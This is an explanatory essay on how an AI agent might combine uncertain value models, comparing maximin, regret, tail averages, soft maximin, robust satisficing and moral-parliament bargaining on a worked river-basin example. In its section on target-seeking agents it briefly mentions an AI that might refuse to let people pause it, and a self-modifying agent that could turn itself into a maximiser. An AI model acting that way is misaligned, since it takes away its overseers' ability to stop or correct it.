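A designer who doesn't trust the zeros or the units might rescale each model so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The designer could instead use *minimax regret*, which picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret on a model is how far its score falls below the best available action's score on that model. Minimax regret doesn't require a common zero, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores leaves its regrets unchanged, but it still requires a common unit.

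| Action | Lowest raw score | Lowest rescaled score | Largest regret (raw scores) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Repair canals | **1** | 0.05 | 95 |
| Upgrade one city's supply | 0.5 | 0.01 | 79 |
| Raise the dam | −2 | **0.17** | **70** |
| Divert the river | −500 | 0 | 501 |

Both alternatives choose the dam. After rescaling, the nature model's scores for the first four actions all lie between 0.99 and 1, because the diversion's very low score accounts for nearly the whole range. The dam's loss of 2 points almost vanishes. Doing nothing drops to joint last place with the diversion, since three models rank it at the bottom.

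These results also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the government bans the diversion, which neither method had chosen. The largest regret is now 19 for the city upgrade and 20 for the dam, so minimax regret switches to the city upgrade. Rescaled maximin switches to the canals, because the dam is now the nature model's worst option and scores 0. Maximin on the raw scores picks the canals with or without the diversion, which is a good reason to prefer it if the raw scores are comparable.

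### Planning for the worst reward function

AI researchers ran into the same problem when they tried worst-case planning with uncertain rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She forgets that it might meet lava. Their robot treats the written reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes she was more likely to write a function the better the behaviour it produced on the training map. That map had no lava, so any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot concludes that it doesn't know what lava is worth. It then draws a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and takes the path *ξ* with the best worst case, where *φ(ξ)* lists the path's features and *w* the reward for each feature:

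$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The experiments used small grid maps. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw features for each square. The engineer's reward gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition she fitted it to 1,000 examples of these familiar terrains. The cautious robot avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally would cross. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier sometimes mislabelled lava as the target. For the cautious robot, inference was harder because the classifier had already labelled the terrain.

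The researchers could apply one worst-case reward function to the entire path or look for a new worst case at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, and it was considerably more reliable. They explain that the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions, so the whole-path version works only if a single sampled function captures the worst case for every terrain at once. The stepwise version can use one function for lava and another for grass.

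The zero point caused trouble here too. If the robot compares two actions and sets the features of the second to zero, it takes the first only when every sampled reward function prefers it. This is a zero-tolerance veto with the second action as the default, and it results only from an arbitrary choice of encoding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tested several reference points, including the starting state, which makes the robot stay where it is when its estimates vary widely, and the average features from training. The average worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. So maximin still partly has the veto rule's problem of choosing a default, because the zero point can act as one. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also uses comparison with baseline features as one way to make the robot cautious.

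A robot that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot would eventually have to ask its designer about such cases.

### One pessimistic model can decide everything

The nature model gives every river-basin action the lowest score of the four models, except doing nothing, which all four score the same. Maximin therefore picks the action the nature model scores highest. The agent would still repair the canals if the city upgrade scored 5,000 on welfare instead of 50, or if the nature model's weight were one in a million instead of 0.1.

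A model can gain this influence just by giving low scores, even if it isn't especially sound or well supported. Subtracting 1,000 from all of the fairness model's scores would make that model determine the choice among the first four actions and the diversion, whose lowest score would then be −920. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note an equivalent case in their theory. If one utility function always gives the lowest certainty equivalent, the agent behaves exactly as if it had only that function, so its uncertainty has no effect. The economist John Harsanyi similarly objected that maximin lets very unlikely possibilities settle a decision.

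The objection is weaker when the models represent people. John Rawls, for example, defended a principle of justice that gives priority to whoever would fare worst. But when a model's weight is the probability that a theory is true, it is hard to see why a theory that is almost certainly false should determine the choice.

A simple reply is to drop models of very low weight before taking the minimum, but the result can then change abruptly at the cutoff. If the agent ignores every model with a weight below 0.15, it drops the nature model. The diversion's lowest score then rises from −500 to 60, and the agent switches from repairing canals to diverting the river. Which models are dropped also depends on how the designer divides up the theories. An environmental theory with a weight of 0.2 would be kept, but if the designer split it into two slightly different versions with 0.1 each, both would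 be dropped.

### Averaging over the worst cases

A more gradual reply is to average over the worst part of the distribution instead of taking the single lowest score. Finance has long used this measure, called conditional value at risk. For each action, the agent sorts the models from lowest score to highest and takes the weighted average of the tail, the lowest-scoring models that make up a chosen share of the total weight. With a share of 30 percent, the dam's tail contains nature (−2, with weight 0.1) and rights (10, with weight 0.2), so its tail average is (−0.2 + 2) / 0.3 = 6. The canals get 2.3, the city upgrade 0.8 and the diversion −127.

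The smaller the tail, the more cautious the rule. For the river basin, a tail of up to about 14 percent selects the canals, as maximin does. Tails between about 14 and 91 percent select the dam, and larger ones select the diversion. A tail of 100 percent gives the ordinary weighted average.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied this idea to robots that infer a reward function from demonstrations. Most earlier work on safety had planned for the worst reward function that fit the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues argue that this makes a robot far too timid. A self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway, for instance. They think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car that sees a strange object in the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford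 to carry on. Their planner therefore lets the user blend the average with the tail average:

$$\max_\pi \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

Here *π* is the robot's policy, *R* is the uncertain reward function, and *ψ* measures how well the policy does under *R*. *α* sets the size of the tail, which contains 1 − *α* of the probability, and *λ* is the weight on the ordinary average. For known environments with a finite number of states and actions, a computer can solve the problem efficiently as a linear programme. In experiments, the method did better than both worst-case and risk-neutral alternatives. The planner can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator instead of in absolute terms, which makes the method similar to minimax regret.

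Typical values of *α* for risky applications are 0.9 and above. At 0.9, the tail in the river-basin table contains only the nature model, but giving the average even a small share changes the result. The agent repairs the canals only if *λ* is below about 0.03. Between there and about 0.99 it upgrades the city's supply, as it does under the veto rule, and above that it diverts the river.

Unlike maximin, a tail average takes account of each model's weight, so it can leave the agent unprotected if an improbable model is right. Suppose the nature model's weight falls to 0.001 and the welfare model gets the difference. With a 30 percent tail, the diversion now wins, scoring about 65 against 13 for the dam.

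*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the same blend to problems with continuous states and actions. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a tail average for an agent that is unsure both how its environment works and what the rewards are. The bad cases in the tail can then come from uncertainty about facts, values or both, and a designer who wants to be cautious only about values would have to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Some developers also score a language model's answers by the lowest rating from several learned reward models.

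### Soft maximin

Another way to soften the minimum is to count every model's score but make losses count for much more than gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several functions that do this. The most successful one transforms each score *x* as follows and then adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

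The constant *c* sets the scale. Each further gain adds less value, while losses grow exponentially. With *c* = 1 and no weights, the city upgrade scores 5.72, the canals 5.48 and the dam 2.49. The diversion's 500-point loss becomes a negative number with 218 digits. The agent therefore upgrades the city's supply. A large gain on one model can now make up for slightly lower scores on the others, which strict maximin does not allow.

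This answers the objection about weights only for small losses. If the agent multiplies each term by the model's weight, the dam wins with 2.13 against 1.96 for the city, so the small loss under the nature model no longer decides the choice. But the penalty for the diversion is so large that the diversion would have no chance even if that penalty had a weight of one in a trillion. The choice also depends heavily on the scale. In the unweighted version, the dam wins if *c* is 0.1 and the canals win if *c* is 10.

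Smith and colleagues tested their agents in four small grid worlds. In two, the agent carries bottles and sometimes drops one, and in one of these the bottles break. In Doors, it can take a short cut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner. Each agent had two objectives, finishing quickly and avoiding side effects, and trained for 5,000 episodes. The researchers repeated every condition 100 times. They compared soft maximin with a plain sum of the two objectives and with a threshold rule by Peter Vamplew and others, which first brings side effects down to an acceptable level and then maximises performance. The scores below are averages during training, on a measure that the agents could not see.

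| Environment | Soft maximin | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

Soft maximin beat the threshold rule in three environments, though the difference was large only in the breakable-bottles world. The two rules performed equally well in those three by the end of training, so soft maximin's advantage came from making fewer mistakes during training. Soft maximin failed badly in Sokoban, apparently because of the scale of the side-effect signal. When the researchers multiplied that signal by 10, soft maximin's score rose to 10.92. Multiplying the same signal by 100 in the breakable-bottles world lowered its score to −3.49.

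An earlier version of the work, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), reports further failures. Soft maximin lost its lead with the breakable bottles and fell far behind in Doors when the researchers applied the function to each separate reward instead of to the agent's estimates of long-run value. Its breakable-bottles score fell to −40.38 when they rounded the performance objective to the nearest 100. They had designed the function for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, but the inputs from the grid worlds had a much wider range. A developer who uses soft maximin therefore has to get the scale of the inputs roughly right beforehand, much as one who uses the threshold rule has to choose a good threshold.

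The same three researchers worried that strict maximin would rarely let an agent with dozens of objectives do anything, because almost every action scores badly on one of them. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), they suggest that the agent should ask a human if soft maximin rejects the action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan is left. The river-basin agent would not need to ask, since it can upgrade the city's supply.

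Some more recent work combines values by a weighted sum instead of focusing on the worst score. One example is *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Vamplew also co-wrote. Its method learns one reward function for each value from people's comparisons, sorts people into groups with similar priorities, and trains a separate policy with its own weights for each group, so no single policy has to be tolerable to every group. This suits services that can treat people differently, but not a plan for a river basin, which has to be the same for everyone who lives there.

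## The robust satisficing view: be good enough on as many models as possible

Under maximin, a single pessimistic value model can decide everything. Robust satisficing limits that power by counting how much of the total weight finds an action good enough. Each model has a threshold, *θ*, and an action satisfies the model if it scores at least that much. The agent adds up the weights of the models that each action satisfies and takes the action with the highest total:

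$$R(a) = \sum_{i:\; s_i(a)\, \ge\, \theta_i} w_i$$

"Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Robust satisficing needs a threshold for each model but no exchange rate between models, because it doesn't matter how far a score is above or below its threshold.

### From uncertain futures to uncertain values

The idea comes from long-term planning. Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called Robust Decision Making for problems where nobody can put reliable probabilities on what will happen. Analysts run a computer simulation many times under different assumptions and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the resulting futures.

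*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early example in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. A search algorithm picked 1,611 plausible scenarios for the simulation to represent a much larger number. The researchers then varied the five parameters that mattered most and measured each policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy in the same scenario. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

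In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND apply the same test to values. They want a strategy that succeeds whichever future arrives and whoever judges the result. They call a strategy robust if it has small regret over a wide range of futures and value measures. They concede that a strategy is rarely good in every future by every value system, and they want decision-makers to know by the end of the analysis which values they have treated as unimportant in making their choice.

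Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory takes a different route to robustness. It starts from a best guess and finds how wrong the guess could be before an action's result becomes unacceptable. If *U(h)* contains every possibility within a distance *h* of the best guess, and *r* is the lowest acceptable result, the robustness of an action is:

$$\hat{h}(a) = \max \{\, h : \min_{u \in U(h)} \text{result}(a,u) \ge r \,\}$$

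In the river basin, suppose the agent's best guess for the nature model's weight is 0.1, but it is unsure. The other three models share the remaining weight in their usual proportions, and the agent requires a weighted average of at least 10. The diversion meets this requirement only up to a nature weight of about 0.13, the dam up to 0.50, and the city upgrade up to 0.57. The agent therefore chooses the city upgrade, even though the diversion has the highest average at a weight of 0.1.

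Mogensen and Thorstad discuss only uncertainty about facts and set aside uncertainty about values. But they treat each probability distribution as a member of a committee that has to choose a policy, and most of their reasoning still works if the members are value models.

### What should count as support

Their argument for robustness begins with the danger of relying on a best guess, since a policy that is best on that guess may be disastrous on another that the evidence has not ruled out. But they also reject rules that give a few committee members too much power. Requiring a policy to be best according to every member gives each one a veto and may leave no permissible policy, while requiring it to be best according to only one lets that member overrule all the others.

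Maximin has a similar fault, because it uses only the most pessimistic member. Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better in between. Mogensen and Thorstad think that policy is clearly preferable. A rule based only on the extremes would rank the two equally, and would choose the other policy if it did even slightly better there.

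Counting support across the whole committee avoids this, but there are several ways to define support. Under the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each member supports only the option it ranks first, as in plurality voting, where each voter picks one candidate. RAND's definition counts an option as acceptable if its regret is small. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, which works like approval voting, where voters may support every candidate they find acceptable.

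They prefer it mainly because plurality voting can split the vote between similar options. In the river basin example without the diversion, the fairness and rights models rank the dam first, so it gets 0.5 of the weight, against 0.4 for the city upgrade and 0.1 for the canals. Suppose the engineers now offer two versions of the dam, one slightly better on fairness and the other on rights. The dams get 0.3 and 0.2, and the city upgrade wins with 0.4. With a fixed threshold of 10, each dam is good enough for models with 0.9 of the weight, just as the original was, so the extra version does no harm. This matters in practice because almost any plan can be divided into many variants.

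A regret threshold has a related flaw, which it shares with minimax regret. Adding an option that loses can change which option wins. Suppose an option satisfies a model if its regret on that model is at most 10. Without the diversion, the city upgrade satisfies 0.7 of the weight and the dam 0.6. Then somebody proposes a compensation scheme that scores 15 on rights and 0 on everything else. The scheme satisfies only 0.3 of the weight, but it raises the best available score on rights from 10 to 15. The city upgrade scores 1 on rights, so its regret there rises from 9 to 14. It now satisfies only 0.5 of the weight, and the dam wins.

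The RAND researchers chose regret partly because decision-makers do not want to look foolish when people later compare their choice with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad consider immunity to such spoilers much more important than avoiding that embarrassment. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but every available policy would then have zero regret.

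None of this shows that approval voting is the best way to run the committee. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the most serious remaining obstacle, because a voting method without a threshold might be better.

### Failures of any size count the same

The fixed-threshold rule gives these totals for the river basin, where all four models have the same threshold:

| Action | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 10, floor of −10 |
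|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair canals | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Upgrade one city's supply | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raise the dam | 0.9 | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Divert the river | 0.9 | **0.9** | Excluded |

At a threshold of 1, the agent repairs the canals, the only action that satisfies every model. The other three plans tie at 0.9 because each scores below 1 on nature. Their nature scores are 0.5, −2 and −500, but the rule counts all three as the same failure.

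This becomes dangerous at a threshold of 10, where the dam ties with the diversion. Breaking the tie by weighted average would favour the diversion, by 26 to 19.8. At a threshold of 11, the dam no longer satisfies the rights model, so the diversion wins outright.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because a single threshold can't both exclude disasters and identify worthwhile plans. At −10, every action except the diversion satisfies all the models, so doing nothing ties with the other three.

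The remedy is to use two thresholds. The agent first excludes any action that scores below a floor on any model, then chooses the remaining action that reaches a higher threshold on models with the most combined weight. With a floor of −10 and a higher threshold of 10, it raises the dam. Since doing nothing scores 0 on every model, this floor excludes the same actions as a veto with a tolerance of 10. Under the veto rule, however, the agent would upgrade the city's supply, which has a slightly higher average score than the dam. It raises the dam under the two-threshold rule because that action is good enough on three models instead of one.

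A fixed floor also handles bad defaults better. It excludes the diversion even if the river already runs through it, whereas the veto rule would keep the diversion. But every option, including the default, may fall below the floor, so the designer must also specify what the agent does then.

### Agents that aim for targets

Some AI researchers want to build agents that aim for targets in everything they do. The SatisfIA research project's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* argues for this approach on the grounds that people may never agree on an objective that is safe to maximise, and even if they did, they might be unable to write it down precisely or verify that an AI was following it.

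A target that only sets a minimum may not stop an agent from maximising. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* cites an objection by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that an agent able to modify itself could meet such a target by becoming a maximiser. An agent that must harvest at least 100 apples could turn itself into one that harvests as many as possible. The project's agents instead aim to harvest 100 on average. They showed promise on simple repeated choices between sources of reward but did poorly in more complex settings. An agent aiming for an exact total needs accurate estimates of how much each action will yield, while a maximiser only has to learn which action is best.

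The project then turned to agents that already have a model of their environment. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for meeting targets on several measures at once. A target is a convex set of acceptable totals, which means that any mixture of two acceptable totals is also acceptable. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

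The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures. Their expected totals form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when there are two measures. By mixing the policies, the agent can reach any point inside it. The simplex must contain at least part of the target.
2. In each state, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it moves the target, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits within what the agent could still achieve after that action.
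3. It calculates probabilities for the candidates so that their targets average out to within the current target, giving the freely chosen action as high a probability as possible.
4. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes what happens, adjusts the target to match and repeats the process.

If some policy can meet the target, the agent's expected totals are guaranteed to fall within it. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent knows it completely, and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

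The agent can use the free choice in the second step to improve safety. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a trusted default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They think choosing at random also helps, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The experiments are small and do not compare the agent's safety with a maximiser's. In randomly generated environments with *d* measures, the search for reference policies took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average, based on 1,000 runs for each *d* from one to eight. In a single ten-step run on a five-by-five grid, the target shrank smoothly and ended inside the original target.

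The guarantee also covers only averages. Suppose the river-basin agent has to keep its expected nature score above −10. It could meet this target by diverting the river with a probability of 2 percent and repairing the canals otherwise, for an expected score of −9.02. Designers can prevent this by making the probability of a particular event one of the measures and capping it, but they have to think of the event in advance. If no policy can meet all the targets, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas robust satisficing still selects a policy that is good enough on models with as much total weight as possible.

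Later work has applied thresholds to language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmlessness score above a threshold. As the model writes, the method estimates how each likely next word would affect both scores. It gives harmlessness extra weight only when the expected score would otherwise fall below the threshold. On a set of safety-related prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the method's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted sum. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness.

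*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) sets a similar threshold for the safety of a model's reasoning as it unfolds. Maximising the safety score could make the answers too cautious and the reasoning worse. The method works only as well as the reward model measures safety.

Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, has since moved from fixed targets towards a gentler form of maximisation. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an AI tends to favour situations where people have more power to achieve their goals. It would ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, but it might sometimes refuse to let people pause it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues this approach with a measure that combines each person's ability to reach their various goals, then combines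 the results across people and over time.

### Hidden probabilities

Critics can object that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. Its advocates at RAND say nobody knows how likely the various futures are, but to say that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, they need a way to measure sets of futures. Counting every future equally amounts to giving each the same probability. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972. Their measure of robustness ranks options exactly as expected utility does if all outcomes are equally likely, acceptable outcomes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.

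Counting probability distributions instead of futures does not obviously help. An agent that assigns a probability to each distribution can average them into one, which gives it precise probabilities after all.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure on a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. When the evidence is poor, perhaps no single distribution is correct and the whole set is the right response to the evidence. Counting the set's members then does not show which one is true. They admit that this reply does not work for futures, since exactly one future will happen. The reply also fits badly with RAND's description of the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist.

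With value models, the total weight of the models that rate an action good enough can be interpreted differently depending on what the weights mean. If they are shares of a population, the total is the proportion of people who find the action acceptable. If they are degrees of confidence in rival theories, one of which is true, the total is explicitly the probability that the action is good enough by the true theory. In that case, the rule is an expected-value rule that first replaces every score with 1 or 0, and its defenders have to explain why, at a threshold of 1, scores of 0.5 and −500 should both become 0.

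### Why stop at good enough?

It also seems irrational to accept a good option when a better one is just as easy to get. Simon's reason for satisficing was that searching takes effort, but the river-basin agent already knows all five options. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that settling for less can be permissible even then. On his view, someone selling a house may accept a good price while knowing they could get a higher one with no more effort.

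Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the weaker claim that robust satisficing is a necessary condition for a rational choice. The agent can then use other grounds to choose among the options that pass. At a threshold of 0, for example, doing nothing, repairing the canals and upgrading the city's supply all pass on every model. The agent can still rule out doing nothing, because it scores lower than the other two on all four models.

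This covers only options that pass equally well. At a threshold of 1, the canals beat the city upgrade outright, although their weighted average is far lower.

A better defence is that the scores are imperfect, so a higher score may not mean a better action. In one test, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* used a reward model whose harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, and the gains in harmlessness eventually levelled off. We don't yet know whether thresholds also stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

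This defence applies only where scores above the threshold are uninformative. If the welfare model correctly scores the city upgrade at 50 points and the canals at only 5, a threshold of 1 discards information that the agent should use.

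## The bargaining view: let the models trade in a moral parliament

Robust satisficing ignores how much is at stake for each model. In a real parliament, a party that feels strongly about one bill can often win it by giving up votes on others. Under the bargaining view, imaginary delegates represent the agent's value models and trade votes in the same way, and the agent does what they would settle on after trading and voting.

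### Delegates and a pretend lottery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked on the idea with Toby Ord, sketched it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). His example is a person who is 90 percent confident in egoism and 10 percent confident in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most questions but make concessions where the utilitarian delegates see the most at stake. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom considered the parliament a roughly correct metaphor and left most of its rules open.

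Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, fill in some of them:

1. Each model gets delegates in proportion to its weight, for example 40 out of 100 for a weight of 0.4.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
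4. In fact there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

The pretence gives small groups some bargaining power. Under an ordinary majority vote, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. If the delegates expect a lottery, ten votes give an option a 10 percent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain for them. A real lottery would occasionally pick an option that almost nobody supports, and the last step avoids this. Human politicians would soon realise that there was no lottery, but the agent can stipulate that its imaginary delegates don't.

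Newberry and Ord think this procedure is better at finding compromises than the expected-value rule, which tends to pick extreme options. Suppose one option scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, a second option scores the reverse, and a third scores 5 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two options has a weighted average of at least 5.5, so the expected-value rule never picks the third, though delegates might well settle on it. But a fair coin toss between the first two options has an expected score of 5.5 on both theories, so delegates who care only about expected scores should prefer the toss to the compromise.

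In the river basin, the welfare, fairness and rights models have 90 delegates between them, and all three rank the diversion first. The nature model has ten, who favour repairing the canals. The nature delegates therefore expect a 90 percent chance of a result that they score at −500. They can offer to move their ten votes from the canals to the dam, which the other delegates like better, if one delegate on the other side also switches from the diversion to the dam. This deal improves the expected score on all four models:

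| | Welfare | Fairness | Rights | Nature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No deal: 90 votes for diversion, 10 for canals | 90.5 | 72.4 | 54.3 | −449.9 |
| Deal: 89 votes for diversion, 11 for dam | 92.3 | 73.4 | 54.5 | −445.2 |

Then the votes are counted, and the diversion wins by 89 to 11. The nature delegates bargained for a slightly lower chance of disaster in the lottery, but no lottery is held, so they gain nothing. A deal would protect them only if it united most delegates behind another plan, and none of the five actions is better than the no-deal lottery on all four models. The procedure works well when the majority likes another option almost as much as its favourite, but this table has no such option.

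Delegates have more to trade when there are more motions. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to work out the model's details collectively, describes a case in which the delegates have nothing to trade because only one decision remains. One theory rates option A vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory rates A a tiny bit better. A parliament seems bound to choose A. Commenters suggested letting the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy motions that the delegates believe are real.

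Taking decisions one at a time can also give the agent circular preferences. Newberry and Ord give three equally weighted theories that rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no consistent ranking fits all three of the agent's pairwise choices. A single session covering every decision of the agent's life would avoid this, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

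### Multiplying the gains

Economists have a more exact theory of bargaining, which does without votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, the outcome that the parties are assumed to get if they fail to agree. If *dᵢ* is the disagreement point's score on model *i*, the agent considers only options that no model scores below it, and chooses the one with the largest weighted product of gains:

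$$a^* = \arg\max_a \prod_i \big(s_i(a) - d_i\big)^{w_i}$$

Taking the logarithm of the product doesn't change which option comes first, and it turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \prod_i \big(s_i(a) - d_i\big)^{w_i} = \sum_i w_i \log\big(s_i(a) - d_i\big)$$

The rule therefore maximises a weighted average of the logarithms of the models' gains instead of their scores. Each extra unit of gain adds less as a model's gain grows, so going from 50 to 100 counts the same as going from 1 to 2. As a gain shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a bargain that leaves one model with no gain ranks below any bargain that gives every model some gain.

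The logarithms also remove the need for a common scale. If a designer multiplies all of nature's scores by 10, nature's gain from every option grows tenfold. With a weight of 0.1, every option's product then grows by the same factor, about 1.26, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to nature's scores doesn't change the gains, because the disagreement point's score rises by the same amount. The expected-value rule, by contrast, switched from the diversion to the city upgrade when nature's unit changed by 11 percent.

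With doing nothing as the disagreement point, the scores in the river-basin table are already gains. The city upgrade's product is

$$50^{0.4} \times 1^{0.3} \times 1^{0.2} \times 0.5^{0.1} \approx 4.46$$

and the product for the canals is about 3.59. The dam and the diversion are not eligible, because the nature model scores them below doing nothing. The agent upgrades the city's supply, as it does under the veto rule, although it ranks the remaining actions by the product of the gains instead of the average score.

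Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules with a single setting for how heavily they penalize inequality. At zero the rule adds the scores, at one it multiplies them, as Nash's solution does, and as the setting grows without limit it depends only on the lowest score. Nash's solution therefore lies between the expected-value rule and maximin.

### Bargaining over lotteries

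In bargaining theory, the parties can normally agree on a lottery. Suppose the agent raises the dam with 20 percent probability and repairs the canals otherwise. The expected scores are 10, 7.2, 4.4 and 0.4, and the product is 5.57, above the city upgrade's 4.46. The nature model scores the dam itself below doing nothing, but it gives the lottery a positive score because the canals are four times as likely.

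The best available lottery has a product of about 7.19 and gives the city upgrade a probability of about 51 percent, the canals 30 percent and the dam 19 percent. If the lottery selects raising the dam, the nature model would then rank doing nothing higher. The bargain therefore holds only if the agent is committed to the result, as the firefighting robot has to be after tossing its coin.

A designer who wants a guarantee about what the agent does, not just about expected scores, would have to rule out lotteries or apply a veto to each possible result of a lottery. Either choice gives up some of the gains from trade between the models.

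### Where the bargaining starts

Doing nothing is only one possible disagreement point. When people bargain, what happens if the talks fail is often a matter of fact. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose for the quality of the decisions it leads to. They consider three kinds:

- a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing or whichever option is best on non-moral grounds;
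- the lowest score available on each model, which may not correspond to any single action;
- a random draw of the models' favourite options, with each model's chance equal to its weight.

Some of the commenters on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* considered the random draw the natural choice, since it is what would happen if the delegates did not trade at all. It is also what Newberry and Ord's delegates expect if they can't make a deal. In the river basin, the three kinds lead to very different choices:

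| Disagreement point | Its scores (welfare, fairness, rights, nature) | Best single action | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | City upgrade | 51% city upgrade, 30% canals, 19% dam |
| Lowest score on each model | 0, 0, 0, −500 | Dam | 87% diversion, 13% dam |
| Random draw of favourites | 90.5, 72.4, 54.3, −449.9 | None that all four models prefer | 90% diversion, 10% dam |

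In the last case there is little to negotiate, because all four models prefer a lottery to the random draw only if it diverts the river with a probability between about 88.6 and 90 percent. At a lower probability, the rights model would lose more than the other plans could make up, and at a higher one, the nature model would be worse off than without a deal. The weights have already shaped the random draw, which is the disagreement point, and the commenters debated whether the weights should count again as exponents in the product. Here that makes almost no difference because the range is so narrow.

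Starting from the lowest scores is no safer, though it looks more neutral. Nature's starting point is −500, so every lottery that sometimes avoids the diversion counts as a gain for nature. The agent's choice also depends on options it doesn't take. If only single actions are allowed, the agent raises the dam, which has a product of 28.2 against 8.9 for the city upgrade. If the government bans the diversion, nature's lowest score becomes the dam's −2, so the dam no longer offers nature any gain and the agent switches to the city upgrade.

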